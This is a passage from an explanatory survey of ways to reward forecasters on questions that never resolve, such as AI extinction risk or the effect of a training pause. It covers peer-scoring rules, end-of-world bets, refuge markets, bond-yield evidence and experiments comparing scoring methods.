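People with unusual evidence don't expect others' estimates to match their own. Suppose everyone starts from a 10% chance of an incident, and one forecaster's evidence raises their estimate to 20%. They expect the others' estimates to have risen only half as far, to 15% on average, so they report 15%. But the others will reason the same way and report only half of their own movement, which makes 12.5% a better answer. The next round gives 11.25%, and the series approaches the 10% that everyone started with. Waggoner and Chen proved that when two players estimate an average under a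 squared penalty, this reasoning always ends at the estimate based on common knowledge alone.

Few people will reason through the whole chain, and someone who assumes the crowd is wise will report honestly. Lehmann notes that proxy scoring's inventors acknowledge the theory does not guarantee honesty.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues choose the crowd more carefully. In *reciprocal scoring*, the organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, ideally superforecasters, who are generalists whose forecasts were unusually accurate in past tournaments. The organizer then splits them into separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

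Forecasters scored against one another may all settle for an easy answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A forecaster who makes no effort says zero. A quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. All three win a large prize if they give the same number, and nothing otherwise. This creates three equilibria, one for each number. If Bob expects the other two to say zero, he has no reason to work harder, because he would lose the prize by giving a different number.

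Now suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, though they needn't know who. Answering zero or 100 million can no longer win, because at least one person will say 500 million. If the prize makes the work worthwhile, and everyone believes that careful work leads to the same number, the only equilibrium left is for all three to work hard. This result holds for any number of players.

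When the subject is AI, the weakest part of this argument is the assumption that careful work leads forecasters to the same number. Two diligent people can study the same evidence about a pause and reach very different estimates. A forecaster who expects this may look for a number that others are likely to pick, such as one from a well-known survey, instead of doing original research.

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest effort, and suggest remedies:

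- A forecaster may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias. Recruiting people with good records makes this less likely.
- Some will be lazy. The organizer can require visible contributions to team discussions and give prizes for written reasoning.
- Friends on different teams may agree on their answers. The organizer can hide who is on which team, or use more than two teams.
- A forecaster may have information that the other team lacks. Large teams that share information make this less likely.

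For the last problem, they suppose that each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should use it. The result depends heavily on the 10% assumption. If each person has a 1% chance, the whole team misses the article 61% of the time. Anyone who does find it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median.

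A formal model in Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, assumes that forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If a is the weight on being close to the truth and b the weight on being close to the other forecasts, the best report is

a/(a + b) × (own estimate of the truth) + b/(a + b) × (expected average of the others).

The model also assumes that before anyone looks at the evidence, every possible answer is equally likely. Each person's evidence then gives their best guess of both the truth and what others will report, so the two terms are equal and everyone reports honestly. A larger prize makes people work harder without making them less honest.

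That conclusion changes if people share a starting estimate. Suppose an honest forecaster would move halfway from the starting estimate to the value their own evidence suggests. If others move a fraction k of the way, the forecaster expects their average to have moved k/2. In equilibrium, everyone's k must satisfy

k = a/(a + b) × 1/2 + b/(a + b) × k/2.

If truth and the prize have equal weight, k is one-third instead of one-half. If the prize has nine times the weight of truth, k falls to one-eleventh. A bigger prize may therefore lead forecasters to do more research but also give them a reason to omit most of their findings from their reports.

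### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, published in 2004, deals with this pull towards the expected answer by asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of the others will give each answer? It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. For a respondent who gives answer k, the score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

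Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is this respondent's prediction of that share, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and α is the positive weight on the second part. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part is a proper scoring rule for the respondent's prediction, and it reaches its maximum of zero when the respondent predicts the shares exactly.

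Honest people with a minority view can do well here because their own view is evidence about other people's. Suppose experts must say whether a new model is dangerous or safe. The model is equally likely to be a type that 40% of experts find dangerous or a type that only 10% do. An expert who finds it dangerous puts an 80% chance on the first type and expects 34% of experts to agree. An expert who finds it safe expects only 22% to answer "dangerous". Under output agreement, the expert who finds it dangerous would do better to answer "safe", which has a 66% chance of matching another honest expert.

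If the model is the first type, 40% of experts answer "dangerous", well above 26%, the geometric mean of their predictions. The table shows the average of the score's first part when everyone else is honest.

| What the expert believes | Answers "dangerous" | Answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| The model is safe | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of expert do best by answering honestly. The organizer doesn't need to know the 40% and 10% figures, because the experts' predictions supply the comparison.

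The proof requires a very large group, so that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. It also requires that everyone start with the same beliefs about how opinions vary and expect others to answer honestly. If experts disagree about how common their own view is for reasons unrelated to the evidence, a "surprisingly common" answer may only show that they misjudged one another. The formula is also hard to explain. Lehmann found this problem with most of these methods, since people cannot respond to an incentive they do not understand.

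### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

Another approach is to adjust the score to account for a peer sometimes being wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) shows how to do this so that, on average, a forecaster gets the same score as if the organizer had known the truth.

Return to the regulator who wants to know which of 200 AI products are vulnerable to a skilled team. A forecaster reports a probability p that one product is vulnerable, and a peer gives a plain yes or no. (If the peer also gives a probability, the organizer draws a yes with that probability.) When the truth is yes, the peer wrongly says no with probability e1, and when the truth is no, the peer wrongly says yes with probability e0. Let S(p, yes) and S(p, no) be the scores the forecast would earn against the truth, and let R(yes) and R(no) be what the organizer pays after the peer says yes or no. The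 payments should be right on average in both cases:

(1 − e1) R(yes) + e1 R(no) = S(p, yes)

e0 R(yes) + (1 − e0) R(no) = S(p, no).

Multiply the first equation by (1 − e0) and the second by e1, then subtract. R(no) cancels, and R(yes) is left with the factor (1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e0e1, which simplifies to 1 − e0 − e1. So

R(yes) = [(1 − e0)S(p, yes) − e1 S(p, no)] / (1 − e0 − e1).

The same steps give

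R(no) = [(1 − e1)S(p, no) − e0 S(p, yes)] / (1 − e0 − e1).

Suppose the forecaster reports 20%, which earns a Brier score of −0.64 if the truth is yes and −0.04 if it is no. The peer misses 30% of the vulnerable products (e1 = 0.3) and wrongly flags 10% of the others (e0 = 0.1). Then

R(yes) = [0.9 × (−0.64) − 0.3 × (−0.04)] / 0.6 = −0.94

R(no) = [0.7 × (−0.04) − 0.1 × (−0.64)] / 0.6 = 0.06.

If the truth is yes, the forecaster receives −0.94 in 70% of cases and 0.06 in the other 30%, which averages −0.64. If the truth is no, the average is 0.1 × (−0.94) + 0.9 × 0.06, or −0.04. Both averages match the true scores. An individual score may still be far from the true score, and 0.06 is above the Brier score's usual maximum of zero.

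Unreliable peers make the payments much more variable. If both error rates were 45%, the same forecast would receive −3.34 or 2.66. If e0 and e1 add up to 1, the peer's answer is unrelated to the truth, and the organizer pays nothing.

The regulator could estimate the error rates by auditing some of the products. Liu and colleagues show that it is also possible without knowing a single answer, by counting how often peers agree. Let q1 be the share of questions on which one randomly chosen peer says yes, q2 the share on which two peers both do, and q3 the share on which three all do. Then e0 and 1 − e1 are the two solutions of x² − sx + t = 0, where

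s = (q3 − q1q2) / (q2 − q1²)

t = (q1q3 − q2²) / (q2 − q1²).

Suppose that 30% of products are vulnerable and peers make the errors above. In the long run, q1 will be 28%, q2 15.4% and q3 10.36%. The formulas give s = 0.8 and t = 0.07, and the solutions are 0.1 and 0.7, so e0 is 10% and e1 is 30%. The regulator also needs to know whether most products are vulnerable. Otherwise, it couldn't distinguish honest answers from those in a world where 70% of products are vulnerable and everyone says the opposite of what they believe.

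The method also gives no reward to people who agree to say yes to everything. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, an earlier version by Liu and Chen (2018), shows that the estimates would then be e1 = 0 and e0 = 1, and that the reward is zero because they add up to 1.

The method needs many similar and independent questions, and even 200 products are not many. The expected counts are about 56 for one peer, 31 for two and 21 for three. If three peers agreed on only 17 products instead of 21, the estimate of e1 would rise from about 30% to 45%, and the estimate of e0 would be slightly negative. Each forecaster must also use the same strategy on every question, and the forecasters' errors must be independent given the truth. If these conditions hold and there are enough questions and forecasters, honesty is the best strategy even when others are dishonest, provided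 the others' reports still contain some information.

For a worldwide pause, the organizer has only one question, which is too few to estimate a panel's error rates. The organizer could use error rates from other questions, but a panel's record on product tests is weak evidence of how often it would be wrong about a pause.

### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, need only one question, because they let forecasters learn from one another. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and post a new probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed chance, say 5%, and the last forecast, r, stands in for the outcome. Someone who moved the probability from q₀ to q receives

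r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

Moving the market's forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.13 if the last forecast is 30%, and loses 0.04 if it is 10%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too little new evidence arrives after them, but nobody knows in advance who they will be. If the last ten forecasters get the flat fee and the market has a 5% chance of closing after each forecast, each forecast has about a 60% chance of earning a score.

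As with proxy scoring, a forecaster does best by reporting the expected value of the stand-in, which here is the last forecast. But the last forecaster has seen this report and many later ones. If the others are honest and reason correctly, the last forecast will include everything this forecaster knows, so the forecaster's best prediction of it is their own belief. The forecaster still has an incentive to mislead later forecasters by exaggerating. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is the best response to others' honesty once enough people with independent evidence come between a forecaster and the last one, because the evidence from those people outweighs the exaggeration. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, everyone receives zero.

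The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs, update them perfectly and know this about each other. It also assumes that their evidence is independent once the truth is fixed.

### One question, two methods

Suppose a government wants to know how much a six-month pause on frontier training would change the chance of a major AI incident over the next two years. The organizer asks forecasters for two probabilities, one if the government imposes the pause immediately and one if it doesn't. Almost all of them have read the same research and think the chance is 7% with the pause and 10% without it. One forecaster, a former employee of an AI company, also knows that several companies would use the pause to prepare new models, then release them all at once with little testing. This raises the forecaster's estimate for the pause to 12%, so they believe the pause would make an incident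 more likely.

Under reciprocal scoring, two teams of 50 submit both probabilities, and the organizer pays them the next day. The former employee thinks there is a 10% chance that the other team has the same information and will have a median of 12%, and a 90% chance that its median will be 7%, so the expected median is 7.5%. If the penalty is the squared distance in percentage points, the average penalty is 22.5 for honestly reporting 12% and 2.25 for reporting 7.5%. The former employee therefore hides nearly all of the information, and the government hears that a pause would reduce the risk by three points.

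With self-resolving markets, the organizer runs one market for each probability. The former employee finds the pause market at 7% and can publicly move it to 12%. If later forecasters infer that only strong evidence could justify the move, the market will on average close at 12%, and the honest report will earn 0.016 on average. If they take it for a mistake or an attempt by the industry to discredit the pause, they will push the market back to 7%, and the report will lose 0.014. Moving to 12% makes money only if the expected closing forecast is above 9.3%.

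The market therefore reveals private knowledge better when forecasters trust each other's reasoning. But the former employee may be unable to explain the jump without breaking a confidentiality agreement, and sceptical forecasters would have good reason to ignore it.

Waggoner and Chen proved that no method can remove this problem in general. Suppose one person might see either of two pieces of evidence, and nobody else sees anything. The others report the same thing in both cases, so the informed person's payment depends only on their own report. A report that pays best in one case therefore pays best in the other, and no payment rule can make the honest answer strictly best in both cases if the two honest answers differ. The more elaborate methods avoid this only by assuming that other people's evidence is related to the informed person's.

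### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose nobody has the former employee's information and the true chance of an incident with a pause is 11%. Both methods will reward forecasters for saying 7%, and anyone who says 11% will lose money.

No change to the payments would correct an error that the whole panel shares. If the forecasters would read the same flawed research whether a pause lowers the risk or raises it, they would submit the same forecasts in both cases. A peer score is calculated only from those forecasts, so it would reward the same ones either way.

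Surrogate scoring would fail here without warning. Suppose the peers who said yes on 28% of questions based their answers on a shared classification of products as vulnerable or safe, and that classification was wrong for a fifth of the products in each group. The peers would agree exactly as often as before, so the organizer would still estimate error rates of 30% and 10%, but the true rates would be about 52% and 16%. The method would correctly estimate how often the peers depart from their shared classification, and would then score everyone against that classification instead of the truth.

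A larger panel doesn't solve the problem either. If forecasters share an error of 4 percentage points and each also makes an independent error of about 5 points, the average of 25 forecasts will typically be off by 4.1 points. With 10,000 forecasts, it will still be off by 4. Larger panels will also look more reliable, because two large panels with the same shared error will have almost identical medians.

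Shared errors are a serious risk for questions about AI policy, because most forecasters rely on the same few surveys, company reports and public arguments. Recruiting people with different backgrounds can help, but peer scoring gives them a reason to imitate the majority. The organizer could also ask the panel related questions that will resolve, such as whether companies will comply with a short national restriction on training, and score the answers against the outcomes. If the panel wrongly assumes that companies will comply with a worldwide pause, its forecasts about the national restriction may reveal the mistake. The related questions would not reveal an error about something that only a worldwide pause would cause, such as a rush of releases when it ends.

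## Theory and market data: bets on outcomes that would end the betting

Peer scoring lets the organizer pay forecasters before a catastrophe could prevent payment. Ordinary bets and scores pay out only after the event, so forecasters have to consider which outcomes would leave someone able to pay them. This distorts their forecasts long before any catastrophe.

### Why forecasters report zero

Suppose an organizer promises to pay forecasters by their Brier scores. If there is no catastrophe, the organizer always pays. If there is one, the organizer pays with probability s. A forecaster who believes the risk is p and reports f has an expected score of

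−(1 − p)f² − ps(1 − f)².

The first term is the penalty for warning of a catastrophe that doesn't come, and the second is the penalty for failing to warn of one that does. The best report is

f = ps / (1 − p + ps),

which is the risk of catastrophe among the worlds where the organizer pays. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% should report 20% if payment is certain, 11% if the organizer would pay after half of all catastrophes, and 2.4% if the organizer would pay after one in ten. After human extinction s is zero, and so is the best report, whatever the forecaster believes. Lehmann gives the example of an adviser who must estimate the risk that a firm will go bankrupt this quarter, and whom the firm will pay when the quarter ends. The adviser should report no risk at all.

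Markets have the same problem, because a contract that pays $1 after extinction is worthless to anyone who buys it. Suppose it trades at 3 cents. A trader who thinks the risk is 1% and one who thinks it is 20% can both sell it and keep the 3 cents, because neither will ever have to pay out. Each sale pushes the price closer to zero. In an ordinary market, buyers who expect a profit push up a price that is too low. Here nobody can profit from being right about the danger, so more traders, or better-informed ones, would only make the price fall faster.

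The opposite contract, which pays $1 in 2040 if humanity survives, can't be used to measure extinction risk either. A government bond that pays $1 in 2040 is also worth something only if humanity survives, so the two should cost the same, say 70 cents. Traders read a probability from a market by comparing the price of a contract with the price of a certain dollar on the same date. Here that comparison gives a 100% chance of survival, however worried everyone is. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show more generally that the price ratio of any two assets that pay on the same date depends only on beliefs about worlds where money still has value. Any sign of extinction risk must therefore come from the terms on which people exchange money now for money later.

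The distortion is only partial for disasters that leave courts and money working. A contract that pays $1 after such a disaster is worth p × s × v, where p is the probability of the disaster, s is the chance that the contract still pays afterwards, and v is the value of a dollar afterwards relative to normal times. Suppose p is 10% and s is 80% for an attack that halves most people's incomes. If a dollar is worth twice as much to people who have lost half their income, the contract is worth 16 cents, and its price overstates the risk. If the attack instead causes inflation that leaves a dollar worth a fifth as much, the contract is worth 1.6 cents. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) expects institutions to weaken as a crisis gets worse. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one to stay alive, and people may stop trusting bank accounts and paper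 money. For an AI-caused cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, s and v would both be close to 1, so an ordinary bet would work.

### Paying the pessimist first

Caplan (2017) describes a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the $100 in the meantime.

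To find the risk at which such a bet breaks even, let A be the payment now, R the repayment and G the interest factor, which is what $1 would grow to by the repayment date. The pessimist receives something worth A × G at that date and expects to repay (1 − p) × R. The two are equal when

p = 1 − (A × G) / R.

If the risk is higher than this, the pessimist expects to gain. Because the $200 rises with inflation, the right interest rate is the real rate, the rate after subtracting inflation. Over 13 years, the break-even risk is 50% at a real rate of zero, 43% at 1%, and 35% at 2%. At 5.5%, the break-even risk is zero because $100 would grow to $200 anyway.

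In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he had asked for this one partly as a joke, to use Caplan's winning streak for humanity's benefit. He warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", so it does not show that he thought the risk was at least 35%. The terms also exclude some ways the world could end. Caplan wins if a person deliberately uses AI to end it, for example, though he said he would have accepted the same odds for all causes.

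The economist Scott Sumner asked in another comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the end of the world either. The objection is serious. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at a real rate of 2%, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and only if the world survived, so the bank loan would be cheaper however high the risk. Caplan comes out ahead whenever the world survives and real rates stay below 5.5%, and if the world ends, his other savings will be worthless too. He called the bet "primarily" one on interest rates. The break-even formula is therefore informative about a pessimist's beliefs only if the pessimist cannot borrow more on ordinary terms.

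The optimist also risks not being repaid. If Caplan thinks there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky won't pay, he can expect only $160, and his real return falls from 5.5% to 3.7% a year. A locked account would protect him, but it would defeat the point of the bet, which is to let the pessimist spend the money before the end. A house is better security because the pessimist can live in it.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet, in which Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation on the same date in 2030. Less than four years remained, so Caplan's real return is more than 18% a year if Colbourn pays. At a real rate of 2%, the break-even risk is about 46%. Colbourn had also accepted a €10,000 bet that ran to the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he thought that AI as capable as people was at most five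 years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. The other bettor put the risk of extinction at one in ten million per year. When beliefs are this far apart, a wide range of repayments would satisfy both people, so we can infer little about either person's beliefs from the amount they settle on.

### Refuge tickets and other substitutes

Hanson looked for something people could trade now that would keep its value until very close to the end. In *Refuge Markets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he proposed selling tickets to a refuge, such as a mine stocked with years of food and power. Forty hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there, and the amateurs would need tickets. The refuge would open every six months for supplies and new residents, and traders could buy and sell the tickets years in advance.

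The price of a ticket would also depend on interest rates, general wealth and the local economy. *Compare Refuge, Resort*, a later Overcoming Bias post, deals with this by pairing each refuge with a resort that is equally plain but offers little protection. The number of resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket then indicates the danger. Suppose a stay at the resort is worth $1,000 and there is a 1% chance of a disaster in which a place in the refuge would save the holder's life. If people value their survival at $1 million, a refuge ticket is worth $11,000, or 11 resort tickets.

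Hanson would also sell tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a particular policy. Suppose a refuge ticket trades for 11 resort tickets without the policy and 6 with it. The protection itself is worth 10 resort tickets without the policy and 5 with it, which suggests that the policy halves the risk. This estimate doesn't require knowing how much people value their survival, as long as the policy changes neither that value nor how well the refuge works.

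A commenter on the first post objected that in a real crisis those in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson replied in a later post that traders need only a substantial chance of getting in. Broken promises would distort the comparison between policies only if traders expected more of them under one policy than the other.

Refuge tickets are less useful for estimating AI risk. If a hostile AI could find and kill the people in a refuge, a refuge ticket would be worth the same as a resort ticket, no matter how great the danger. A policy that made survivable disasters unsurvivable would lower the price of refuge tickets and so appear to make the world safer.

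A flat fee paid in advance also removes the reason to report zero, but it does not reward careful work. An organizer could hire people with good records on ordinary questions and hope that their habits carry over.

Another option is to bet on lesser disasters, which leave people able to collect, and use those forecasts as indicators of larger ones. Hanson's 2007 chapter shows how uncertain that step can be. Deaths in wars roughly follow a power law, in which wars ten times as deadly are only about 2.6 times rarer. If a disaster's strength alone determines who dies, extending this pattern gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction each year. If people also differ in their ability to survive, the chance is about 1 in 500,000, assuming that humanity needs a hundred survivors. Both estimates fit the same record of past wars. *futarchy xrisks and near misses* argues that the main obstacle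 is people's irrationality about such risks, which markets do little to correct, rather than the difficulty of collecting winnings.

### Reading AI risk from interest rates

An advance-payment bet exchanges money now for money later, and so does every bond. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to cause extinction, they would see less point in saving. If they expected it to make everyone much richer, they would also save less, because they would need the extra money less in the future. Either way, borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates. In the simplest version of the theory,

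r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. The term ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and it includes the annual risk of extinction.

With σ at 1, ρ at 1% and growth at 1%, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A smaller rise is hard to interpret because it could reflect either extinction risk or faster growth. An added extinction risk of 3% a year would raise the rate from 2% to 5%, and so would an increase in growth from 1% to 4%. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that deliberately combines the two possibilities, because Karnofsky expects AI to transform the economy but is undecided whether the results will be very good or very bad.

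To test the part of their argument about growth, Chow and colleagues used yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and other countries, along with professional forecasts of growth and inflation covering 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. They had no similar data on expected extinction, so the part about extinction rests on theory and on research into how the risk of death affects saving. Share prices are even harder to interpret, since rapid growth could raise profits but would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them.

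In an interview that Sumner quotes on his blog, Halperin says that market prices do not point to a dramatic economic speed-up in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty. If the theory is right, low rates are also evidence that investors do not expect extinction soon. They are weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely, because an investor who spots the danger has little to gain by betting on it. Someone who bets on rising rates can profit if others come to share their fears before the catastrophe, but not if the catastrophe comes first.

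### What happened when companies released new models

Later studies looked at how rates moved when investors learned something new about AI. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields before and after 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was largest around the 17 releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected general AI sooner. The simple theory predicts that yields would instead rise if faster progress makes extinction or rapid growth more likely.

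The evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the overall result was statistically significant in windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039), but not in windows of 30 days (p = 0.132). In a simple model, the average release reduced expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or some of each. An extreme outcome is either extinction or an economy so abundant that money no longer matters, because a future dollar is worthless in both cases. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that probability add up to about 2.9 percentage points, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large.

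Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same date would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in extinction risk alone cannot affect the ratio of their prices. That ratio did change for longer-term bonds, so something other than extinction risk must have affected it.

Two further studies used different sets of releases or measures of interest rates:

- Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones. The overall effect was close to zero.
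- Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied estimates of the long-run real rate, which had risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. In the three-day windows around AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about AI therefore does not explain the rise.

Economists have proposed several reasons why good news about AI might lower interest rates. In a paper that Andrews and Farboodi attribute to Caleb Maresca, a model shows growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards people who hold risky assets, leaving those who rely on safe bonds worse off. Sumner finds the assumptions about income distribution in such models implausible.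 In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest that growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US government default, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

High interest rates would be ambiguous too. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses a different model, which assumes that households with more wealth when advanced AI arrives will control more of its labour. In the model, households compete to save beforehand, and interest rates rise substantially without any fear of extinction.

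### From the level of risk to the effect of a policy

Suppose Congress unexpectedly passes a pause on AI training and long-term real rates fall by 0.3 percentage points. In the simple formula, with σ at 1, investors may think that the pause has cut the annual risk of extinction by 0.3 points, that it has cut growth by 0.3 points and left the risk unchanged, or that it has raised the risk by 0.2 points and cut growth by 0.5. The vote could also reveal that legislators have seen alarming evidence, in which case rates would reflect that evidence as well as the pause.

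Advance-payment bets would separate the risk of extinction from expected growth. An optimist could agree to pay a pessimist $100 on the day Congress votes on the pause. Four years later, the pessimist would repay one amount if the pause had passed and another if it had failed. If the most the pessimist would agree to repay is $125 with a pause and $143 without one, and the real interest rate is zero, the implied risks of extinction are 20% with a pause and 30% without. These are conditional forecasts, so the difference between them is the effect of the pause only if the vote reveals nothing else about the danger. Refuge tickets tied to a policy have the same limitation.

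The method is also imprecise when risks are small. If a pause would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, the break-even repayment would fall from $102.04 to $101.01. An error of a quarter of a percentage point in the annual interest rate would change the repayment by about as much over four years, and so would a 1% chance that the pessimist fails to repay.

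## Experiments: does peer scoring make forecasts more accurate?

Researchers test peer scoring on questions that will soon resolve, but calculate the peer-scored group's rewards without using the answers. The most useful comparison is with a group paid a flat fee, because simply asking people is the realistic alternative to peer scoring when a question will never resolve.

### A randomized test of reciprocal scoring

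Karger and colleagues ran what they describe as the first large-scale test of this kind. On 4 and 5 June 2021, 1,479 people from the survey site Prolific forecast ten quantities for 30 June, on topics including COVID-19, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. For each quantity they gave a median and the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The researchers excluded 195 people who failed comprehension or attention checks, finished in under 15 minutes or gave logically impossible answers, which left 1,284.

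Everyone received $5 and was randomly assigned to one of three groups, which differed in how people could win more. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes would go to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery would pick the five winners. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for prizes based on outcomes.

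The main measure of accuracy was the squared error of each person's median forecasts, scaled so that zero is the control group's average and one unit is the control group's standard deviation. Lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

| Group | People | Main measure, median | Main measure, mean | All five percentiles, median | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.32 | 37 |
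| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.18 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did not differ significantly from Brier scoring (p = 0.40) and did better than no scoring (p = 0.001). The reciprocal and Brier groups also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

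This doesn't establish that the two methods work equally well. The means differ by 0.06 in favour of Brier scoring, with a margin of error of about 0.13, so the true gap could be as large as 0.19, which equals the Brier group's advantage over the control group. The reciprocal group's mean advantage over the control group was 0.12, with a similar margin of error. The evidence that reciprocal scoring helps therefore comes from comparing people's ranks, which reduces the influence of a few wildly wrong answers. Karger and colleagues had chosen that kind of test in advance, and it is sensible for online volunteers.

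Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring when the researchers used all five percentiles (p = 0.03). But their formula adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, which penalizes people for giving wide ranges. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone whose five percentiles were 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets a penalty of 1,125, while someone who gave 80 for all five gets 125. The reciprocal group may therefore have been less accurate, or it may only have given wider ranges.

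The superforecasters' lead over the control group was almost three times as large as the gain from either scoring method. They also spent about three times as long on the questions, so the gap reflects effort as well as skill. An organizer with a limited budget might still improve accuracy more by recruiting better forecasters than by refining the payment formula.

### Predicting a panel or predicting equals

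The reciprocal group had to predict the forecasts of a panel whose members were better at forecasting than they were. Lehmann notes that this makes the experiment closer to a test of proxy scoring, which replaces the outcome with a crowd's estimate, than to a test of reciprocal scoring between two similar teams. The participants had good reason to trust the panel more than themselves, and so to report their real beliefs, whereas members of two equal teams might wonder whether the others were biased or lazy.

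The superforecasters also had an incentive to predict the outcomes accurately, though the participants did not know this. Nobody could give the panel that incentive on a question that never resolves.

Experiments on rare events are especially relevant to catastrophes. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) compared several scoring methods for forecasts of low-probability events. Proxy scoring made people significantly more accurate than unrewarded questioning did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. Differences between small probabilities are hard to detect in such tests. If the true chance of an event is 3%, a forecaster who says 1% scores only 0.0004 Brier points worse on average than one who says 3%.

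A study of film revenues in Australia by Court and colleagues (2018) is less informative, partly because it had no control group. The researchers rewarded 167 people for being close to the group's median, and the participants' forecasts were better than random guesses. The same people were much more accurate on other questions that the researchers scored against outcomes, but those questions may have been easier.

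### Coordination and effort

Paying people to agree can make their answers less truthful. *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, tested an early form of peer prediction in a repeated online game. In each round, players privately saw one of two possible signals and then reported either one. The instructions showed what they would earn for each combination of reports. According to Lehmann, players quickly settled on dishonest answers that paid more than honest ones. Players who received a fixed payment were more truthful.

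Coordination was unusually easy in the game because each round had only four possible results and players had many rounds to learn. Reporting honestly also took no work, since players only had to repeat what they had seen. A panel that researches a hard question and answers once has fewer chances to coordinate, and its members need more of an incentive to do the research.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested whether people work harder when paid through *peer betting*, in which they bet on what others will answer. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. They could draw a marble from the true box as evidence, but only after doing an extra unpaid task. Lehmann reports that people who could win money for choosing correctly did the most extra tasks, peer bettors did fewer, and people on a flat fee did the fewest. Participants who did more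 extra tasks also made better predictions.

This is some of the clearest evidence that peer-based rewards can improve accuracy by getting people to gather information. The researchers explained the payments in full and never hinted that honesty was the best strategy. But in a separate study, a very similar method, the Bayesian market, had no effect on truthfulness.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most but did not explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well, whether or not anyone calculates the scores.

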